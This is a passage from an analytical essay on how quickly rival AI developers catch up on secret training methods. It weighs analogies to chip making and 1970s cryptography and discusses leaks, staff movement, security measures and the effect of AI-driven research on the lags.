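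Pilz and colleagues also expect smaller developers to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, since the leader eventually has no room to improve. Secrecy would only delay this, because cheaper hardware alone would eventually let the followers reach the ceiling. Whether a ceiling exists can depend on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare two programmers who use AI. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The AI's success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually serve this programmer almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can finish reliably. Task length has no obvious limit, so this programmer will keep getting more from the leader's model than from a cheap one.

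## Whether lags from chips and cryptography carry over to machine learning

To calculate how large a leader's edge is, a forecaster needs an average lag for secret training methods, and machine learning offers few dated examples. Chip making and cryptography have better records, so it is tempting to borrow their lags. The argument would go like this:

1. In chip making and cryptography, followers typically took two to four years to match or rediscover what the leader had, and sometimes much longer.
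2. Training methods resemble chip processes and cryptographic discoveries in the respects that made those lags long.
3. Followers will therefore typically take years to acquire the leaders' training methods too.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good, at least for followers who succeeded, but the second step is weaker. If chip makers lagged because a new factory takes years to tune, their lags are a poor guide to machine learning, which has no factories.

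### Nine properties of know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an algorithmic insight by six properties. Four affect how hard it is to protect: its size, how many employees need access to it, the medium that holds it (such as code, documents or someone's memory), and how much outsiders can infer about it from the product (its observability). The other two affect how much a rival would gain from it. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it.

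This list explains how know-how gets out better than it explains what a follower has to do next. Three more properties affect the lag: whether the follower needs special equipment, how much practice it needs, and how many researchers are independently looking for the same thing. The table applies all nine properties to Samsung's 18 nm memory process, differential cryptanalysis as IBM knew it in the 1970s, and reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

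| Property | Chip process | Cryptanalytic method | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of steps, each with its own settings | A few pages | A few lines for the core idea, far more for the full training system |
| Access | Hundreds of engineers, plus suppliers | A small team and the NSA | Dozens for the details, many more for the general idea |
| Medium | Recipes, machine settings, engineers' skill | Locked documents and memory | Code, documents, messages and memory |
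| Observability | Structure visible in a teardown, steps mostly not | Design rules partly visible, their purpose not | High for a new kind of model, near zero for a better data filter |
| Transferability | Low, since each factory needs its own adjustments | High, since it worked on many ciphers | Usually high, though the gain may depend on scale |
| Shelf life | Years | 16 years until publication | Weeks to years |
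| Special equipment | A factory costing billions | Almost none to understand it | Little for a small test, thousands of chips for a leading model |
| Practice | Years | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Independent researchers | A few companies | Very few outside government | Many well-funded teams |

The entries are rough judgments, and another choice of examples would change some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that one insight often exists in several forms at once. A training recipe can be code, an internal document and something its developers remember, and each form can leak differently. The same is true of chip processes. The idea behind quadruple patterning can be stated in a sentence or two, but SMIC needed years to build a good process around it.

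The amount of information needed to explain an idea is a poor guide to its value. The attention mechanism, the main component of the transformer, is among the most valuable ideas in machine learning, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

### How far training a model resembles making chips

The best argument for the chip analogy is that large training runs need scarce hardware, and research on training methods increasingly does too. Barnett found that the computation used to develop new techniques grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, developing the median new technique in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips. Developing a technique can also need many chips but very little computation. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed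 for training across many chips, took negligible computation to test, but its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Practice matters as well. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same system as GPT-4. Repeating an old success is much easier. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could probably now rebuild GPT-4. This looks like a learning curve, in which each jump in scale brings new problems, much as a new process node does in chip making. Daniel Selsam, another OpenAI researcher, gave another reason that repetition is easier: people know it can be done. Rivals get that benefit without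 any practice of their own.

Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on computation for experiments than on their final training runs, though followers should be able to skip many experiments if copying is easy. Some of those experiments are presumably original research, so the figures do not measure how much work it takes to reproduce someone else's method. Even a follower that understood a new method at once might have to train a new model to use it, which Epoch AI supposes would take about three months. This delay is shorter for methods that improve an existing model, as DeepSeek's method did to produce R1.

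Chip making is a poor analogy for machine learning once one engineer has a method working, because software is easier to copy. A colleague can run the same code on the same type of chip and get the same result, while a chip maker has to adjust its recipe for each factory. Testing can also be quicker. Nine of the 36 techniques in Barnett's collection used negligible computation, and several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A team can check these faster versions by comparing their output with the old version's, without training a whole model.

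The equipment is also easier to get for machine learning than for chip making. A company can rent AI chips from a cloud provider and practice training models on them, whereas paying TSMC to make its chips gives it no practice in manufacturing.

Dario Amodei compared chip making and machine learning in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in AI chips, but said DeepSeek had become the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amodei was arguing for export controls, which gave him a reason to stress China's weakness in chips, but not to praise a Chinese competitor's engineers. If he was right, China was years behind in hardware but nearly level in inventing training methods.

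The chip analogy therefore works best for followers that are short of computing power. They may understand a method perfectly and still need years to match the leader's results. The analogy gives little reason to expect a multi-year lag for a rival with plenty of chips and experienced engineers.

### How far secret methods resemble secret cryptography

A training method, like an attack on a cipher, can stay hidden inside a company until someone else finds it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives two examples in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept its work on reasoning models quiet for about ten months before releasing o1.

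A secret can quickly become common knowledge among rivals, as when at least three companies had the Chinchilla rule by the time DeepMind published it. Leaders may also be poor judges of how far ahead they are, so their own estimates deserve some caution. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about its reasoning method. GCHQ made the opposite mistake when it underestimated Diffie and Hellman.

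Machine learning differs most from the cryptography of the 1970s in the number of people looking for new methods. Few people outside government worked on ciphers then, whereas many companies now pay large teams to improve training. These companies also need to sell products. GCHQ could keep public-key encryption secret for decades because it had nothing to sell, but OpenAI could profit from o1 only by letting customers use it, from which every rival could learn what kind of method to look for.

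Staff also move between AI companies in a way that GCHQ's mathematicians could not. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. In the American network for 2022, the best-connected of 2,255 firms had exchanged AI workers with 711 others. Across the three regions studied, the top tenth of firms increased their share of incoming AI workers from 56% to 73%. But about 27% of the most central American firms dropped out of that group each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers.

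Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, so most of the workers in these figures probably knew nothing that a leading laboratory would want to hide. The study also left out moves between regions, so it cannot show how much know-how spreads from America to China.

The law only partly restrains this movement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop researchers from taking their tacit expertise to a new employer. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that trade-secret law also does not protect information that outsiders can readily work out, whereas an intelligence agency can classify such information.

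However, a field with many researchers may still have none looking in the right place. A new way of filtering training text is one of thousands of ideas they could investigate. A commenter on Shlegeris's post, who appears to work at an AI company, wrote that companies had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information flowed between leading laboratories than from them to open-source developers. That would resemble the 1970s, when IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis long before universities did. Cryptography is probably a better guide to how much the lags vary than to their typical length.

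### How much the secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American companies' algorithmic secrets, if kept, could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computation. He thought security was dismal because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

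This advantage implies a lag of roughly two to four years. Aschenbrenner put the trend in algorithmic efficiency at half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, so a tenfold advantage takes two years of private progress and a hundredfold advantage takes four. In effect, he expected well-kept AI secrets to last about as long as secrets in chip making and cryptography. A lag of four months, close to the one between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, would give an advantage of only about 1.5-fold. He expected extra gains from methods that make a trained model more useful, so the lag needed for a tenfold advantage may be somewhat shorter than two years.

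Some of his forecasts can now be checked. He expected the next breakthrough to come from areas such as reinforcement learning, and reasoning models fit that forecast well. He also thought that China would obtain the key ideas within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. DeepSeek released R1 within that period, but it seems to have developed its method largely by itself, in which case better security at the San Francisco labs would not have stopped it. Finally, he expected open models to fall much further behind within a couple of years because the leading companies had stopped publishing, but in 2026 open models were still only months behind on most benchmarks.

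Aschenbrenner could reply that he predicted a widening gap only if the secrets did not leak. We would expect short lags if leaks are common, but also if rediscovery is easy. These explanations have opposite implications for security policy, and benchmark scores cannot distinguish them.

He also cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though someone could give it away in an hour's conversation. Their example shows that small secrets can be kept, but people tend not to hear about the firms that lost their edge.

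Shlegeris thinks that AI companies have little "secret sauce". He estimated that he would learn as much by seeing 2.5 months into the future as by joining a leading company, which was similar to the median estimate of the company staff he had asked. At the rate Aschenbrenner used, 2.5 months of progress would be a factor of about 1.3.

The two men were answering different questions, though. Shlegeris was interested in information that helps make AI safe, and he already hears a lot of gossip from inside the companies. Someone trying to build a competing model would care about details of code and data that Shlegeris would ignore. Shlegeris's main evidence is that open models are close behind despite less computation and worse data, though he accepts that distillation may hide part of the gap in methods.

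The commenter who believed that companies had kept many secrets had trouble reconciling that belief with how close open models were to closed ones. They suggested that distillation might explain more of the closeness, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Benchmark results are consistent with all three explanations.

A secret can be very valuable without determining who leads. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A method that cut training costs by a tenth would save $100 million for a company that spends $1 billion on training. The method would be well worth stealing, but it would make training only 1.11 times as efficient. A company would need about 22 such methods for a tenfold advantage, even if their gains multiplied perfectly, which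 they often don't.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen method keeps its value longer than a stolen model because it can improve several generations of models. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that methods deserve protection even when the current models don't.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can close the whole gap, even by copying, distilling and inventing their own methods, which implies that chips matter more than secrets. A poorer company has more reason to gamble on an unusual method that might save computation, because it loses less if a run fails. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

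Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that whether companies should protect an insight depends on, among other things, how much harm it could enable and how likely others are to discover it independently. They don't judge which insights companies should protect. If a rival would find a method within four months anyway, expensive protection delays the rival by at most four months. The same protection could be worth far more for a method that might otherwise stay private for five years. It is hard to tell in advance how long a method would stay private.

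### What could make the lags longer

Companies could publish even less. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that as models became more capable of harm, it would be important for safety to limit information about how they were made. OpenAI later did not disclose the architecture, training data or training methods of GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Publishing less slows followers that depend on papers more than it slows large rivals.

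Tighter security would affect those rivals more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, from measures resembling ordinary good business practice to isolated buildings, strict vetting and a ban on remote work. At every level above the first, the main principle is to divide information so that few people know everything. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams.

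Aschenbrenner thinks the slowdown from security is clearly acceptable, because an advantage that grows at 90% of its former speed is better than none. That comparison assumes that everything would leak without the security measures. If the measures slow the leader's research by 10% and don't affect the follower's, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress a year. It therefore ends up further ahead only if the measures have lengthened the lag by more than 2.4 months after two years, or more than six months after five. The case for security is stronger if the follower relies heavily on copying, because a slower leader then gives it less to copy.

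Unreleased models could also lengthen the lags. Competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Shlegeris expects this pressure to weaken if one company pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research. If that company withheld its models, rivals would have no product to study or distill, but they might still learn what was possible. When Shlegeris wrote, Anthropic was not planning to release its Mythos model, but it had published test results a month after its staff began using it.

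### What AI research could do to the lags

AI systems that do research could shorten the lags by making rediscovery easier. In 2026 they solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Proofs and the attack on HAWK are easy to check. Faster ways of doing the same calculation are also easy to check, so they are probably among the training methods that AI will rediscover first. Methods that need long training experiments, like the one in Epoch AI's rediscovery test, will probably take longer.

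AI could shorten the matching lag even without inventing anything, because a follower with good coding models would need fewer people and less time for implementation work like EleutherAI's.

The leaders would also benefit, possibly more than the followers. They have the best models first and more chips to run them on, so Epoch AI expects that AI research could widen the gap in capability. This gap can widen even if the lag in months stays the same, because the same lag means a larger difference in capability when efficiency grows faster.

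If AI systems do most of the research, the number of independent researchers on each side will depend on how many chips that side can run. A shortage of chips would then delay a follower's discoveries as well as its training runs, and lags in machine learning would come to depend on equipment much as those in chip making do.
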